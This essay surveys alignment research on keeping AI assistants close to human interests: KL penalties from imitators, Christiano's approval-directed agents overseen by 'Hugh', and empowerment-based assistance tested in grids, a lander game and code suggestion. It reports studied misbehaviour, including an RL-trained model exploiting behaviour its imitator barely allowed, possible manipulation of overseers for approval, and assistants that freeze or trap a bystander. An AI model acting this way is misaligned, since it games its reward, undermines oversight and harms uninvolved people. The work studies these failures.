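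*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why the usual penalty on KL divergence from the imitator may not keep the trained model close to human behaviour. An imitator can't reliably predict what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it should give some probability to things she would never do. Suppose it gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to the treasurer draining the pension fund. A model that drains the fund every time then has a KL divergence from the imitator of only ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which is about the same as picking the best of 2,700 of the imitator's answers. If developers could measure divergence from the treasurer herself, who would never drain the fund, the penalty would be infinite.

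More data helps little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues proved that after any such event, a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward with only a modest KL divergence from an ideal imitator. They also trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found that it exploited simple behaviour to which its imitator still assigned some probability. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and suggest using the imitator that asks for help instead.

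### Approval-direction

Christiano's alternative, set out in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, has an AI called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Before acting, Arthur considers every available action and predicts how Hugh would answer a question like "on a scale from 0 to 1, how good is this action?" if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything himself, so one Hugh could oversee many Arthurs.

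Arthur has to predict how strongly Hugh approves of each action, not just which action Hugh thinks best. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead rates waiting 0.995 when the bridge is safe, the expected rating of waiting rises to 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995, and Arthur waits. Alternatively, Hugh could rate driving highly only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe.

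In another essay on Arbital, Christiano argues that approval-directed agents don't need a very accurate model of people to avoid disaster. An AI needs only "the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. An AI with a slightly wrong model of the user would often still predict that she would want it to ask her what to do and not manipulate her, which would give her the chance to correct its other mistakes.

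Yudkowsky objected that the AI might learn that people approve of whatever maximises some measure of value, get the measure slightly wrong, and kill its users because doing so maximises the mistaken measure. Christiano replied that people would find this prediction of approval comically bad, so a good predictor should at least be unsure of it. The evidence on approval supports him, since even GPT-3.5 could reliably tell good deeds from bad ones in familiar scenarios.

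Ryan Carey, another commenter, raised an objection that is harder to answer. Christiano's claim holds if the AI picks among the kinds of things people ordinarily do, but an AI that searches for the action with the highest predicted rating may find a disastrous one that its model overrates. This overoptimisation can undo the protection that a vague understanding provides.

Christiano suggests making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed too. Hugh would not approve of a search for actions that exploit his blind spots, so Arthur would not carry one out. Christiano thinks the most important open question is probably whether anyone can build such an agent without unintentionally giving it goals of its own.

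### When the overseer doesn't understand the plan

Arthur, an approval-directed agent, acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits his decisions. In chess, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Similarly, an approval-directed agent writing a budget would pass over a brilliant refinancing plan if the treasurer couldn't see its merits after a few hours.

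In 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discussed two difficulties that Abram Demski, another researcher, had raised in 2018. The first is that a useful AI might have to evaluate billions of plans, more than a person could inspect, so it needs a learned substitute for the overseer, which may make mistakes the overseer would not. The second is that even a perfect substitute would be limited by what the overseer knows. If an AI designing new nanotechnology considers using an effect its overseer has never heard of, predicting the overseer's rating won't show whether the idea is good.

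Christiano's answer is to make the overseer more capable. Hugh could use powerful computers, assistants and advice from other approval-directed AIs, and his abilities could grow along with Arthur's. Christiano thinks it would be enough if Hugh could evaluate in a few days a decision that Arthur makes in seconds. This might work for the refinancing plan, which an adviser could explain to the treasurer, but it is less clear that it would work for research that depends on concepts nobody has yet.

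As Hugh gets more help and time, Arthur's task shifts from predicting ordinary approval towards predicting reflective endorsement. Christiano warns that thinking for a very long time might change Hugh's priorities, and he prefers "a few hours" partly because Hugh's answer is then easier to predict. Choosing how long Hugh should think therefore means trading the quality of his judgement against the accuracy of Arthur's predictions.

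Byrnes still sees some promise in the idea. People who admire someone honest and take pride in their own honesty usually won't deceive that person to win approval, because they imagine how the person would react to the plan itself. An AI that judged its plans by its overseer's present standards might likewise reject manipulation that would earn a higher rating later, though Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build such an AI.

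### Opening doors

Empowerment avoids asking what the person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use a standard definition from information theory. If *A* is a sequence of actions the person might take from situation *s*, and *S* is the situation that results, then her empowerment is

E(*s*) = max I(*A*; *S* | *s*), where I(*A*; *S* | *s*) = H(*S* | *s*) − H(*S* | *A*, *s*).

H measures uncertainty in bits, and the maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. The first term is the uncertainty about what will happen before anyone knows what she does, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once her actions are known. The difference is how much knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about the future. If a storm blows her into a random room whatever she does, the future is uncertain but her empowerment is zero.

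When each action has only one possible result, a person's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of situations she can reach. Du and colleagues imagine a person facing four closed doors that a robot controls. Door A is too small for her, and D leads to the same place as C. With every door closed, she can only stay where she is, so her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. Opening B gives her two possible locations, or 1 bit, and opening C as well gives her three, or about 1.58 bits. Opening A and D adds nothing. A robot that maximizes her empowerment therefore opens both B and C without having to guess which one she wants. If she wanted C, a robot that guessed B would leave C shut.

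But the robot does have to predict that she can't fit through A. If it overestimates what she can do, it will waste effort on options she can't use. An assistant makes the same mistake when it arranges complicated refinancing offers for a treasurer who can't evaluate them.

### Tests with people and simulated people

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference on a small grid. Four blocks trapped a simulated person in the centre, and an AI could move the blocks. They ran each version of the test 100 times with different goals.

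| What the AI did | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Inferred it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treated every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximised empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was faster when the AI had a short, correct list of goals. Otherwise, the AI sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the AI no further evidence about where she wanted to go.

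Twenty people also tried to land a simulated spacecraft with an AI copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Adding a rough measure of empowerment to the copilot's reward raised the average success rate from 17% to 33%, mainly by making the craft more stable. The copilot was still rewarded for successful landings, so it didn't rely on empowerment alone. When Du and colleagues weighted empowerment too heavily, the copilot hovered, which kept every landing site available but prevented the person from landing at any of them.

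*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) measures *effective empowerment*, the influence people have given how they actually behave, rather than the most they could have. This measure is easier to estimate in complicated settings, but it makes the calculation depend on behaviour again. In a cooking game with a simulated human partner, the method scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 39 for an AI that inferred the partner's reward and 69 for one that acted at random. Its lead was smaller in the other two kitchens. Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people.

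They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, more effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward people achieve. The average is over goals spread evenly across everything that could happen, so it treats a flooded town hall as no less likely a goal for the treasurer than a dry one. The proof usefully links options to success, but it doesn't show that empowerment helps someone with ordinary human goals.

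*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to an assistant that suggests code, training it to complete what the programmer is likely to write next and to stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. Suppose the assistant may continue as long as its whole suggestion has at least a 1 in 16 (6.25%) chance of being what the programmer would write. If the next four words have chances of 90%, 80%, 50% and 10%, the first three together have a 36% chance and all four have a 3.6% chance, so it suggests three words.

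In a study of 18 programmers, 78% said they would enjoy using this assistant more than one whose suggestions were cut off at a fixed length. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's. Its suggestions were also fewer and about half as long, so participants may have liked being interrupted less. The study did not measure whether the assistant made them able to do more, but Ellis and colleagues found that a similar assistant helped a simulated programmer solve more problems.

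This version of empowerment depends mostly on predicting behaviour, but predictable choices can be important. Such an assistant would fill in the name of the treasurer's usual insurance broker, even though on reflection she would want competing bids.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Other people's options in the town matter too, not just the treasurer's. If an AI reserves every available contractor for her, the manager of the town's schools may be unable to get a roof repaired. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how often such side effects occur. They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in each of 400 randomly generated grids, and trained the assistant to help only the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if she had less influence than she would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

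| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered, empowerment assistant | Bystander disempowered, goal-inference assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander without being told to. Some blocked her goal, and others left her trapped in a corner because freeing her didn't help the user. The goal-inference assistant often froze her when she came near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated her movements as interference, whereas the empowerment assistant already allowed for random movements in its calculations.

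The results suggest that empowering a user can cause harm, but they aren't a reason to prefer goal inference, which did much worse once the assistant became more capable. The experiments used tiny grids with simulated people, and Yang and colleagues measured influence only three steps ahead.

An obvious remedy is to maximise the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander, which Yang and colleagues tried in 110 grids. The ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective increased her empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally, and they point out that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

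### Which options count?

Someone also has to decide which of one person's options matter. Suppose an AI can let the treasurer choose either among 20 colours for the town hall or whether to repair the water mains now or later. The choice of colour gives her log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of influence, and the choice about repairs gives her 1 bit. An AI that only counts bits would offer her the choice of colour. To recognise that the repairs matter more, it needs some information about what she or the town values.

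Even deciding that two outcomes are the same can involve values. In the door example, D adds nothing because it leads to the same place as C. But if the person wanted to avoid someone standing behind C, the two doors would be different options for her. A designer who describes outcomes only by location has already decided that such differences don't count.

Rough knowledge may be enough. An assistant could refuse to help poison the reservoir, and weigh choices about water more heavily than choices about paint, without predicting whether the treasurer would endorse the repair delay after studying it for a month. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, so that an AI can help directly when it has good evidence of what someone wants and keep that person's options open when it doesn't.

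But people often want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them far fewer places to go on holiday. An AI that maximised their options might try to stop them. Similarly, if the treasurer signs a ten-year contract to repair the water mains, she gives up the freedom to spend that money on something else. To help her sign it, the AI has to recognise that she values sound pipes more than that freedom.
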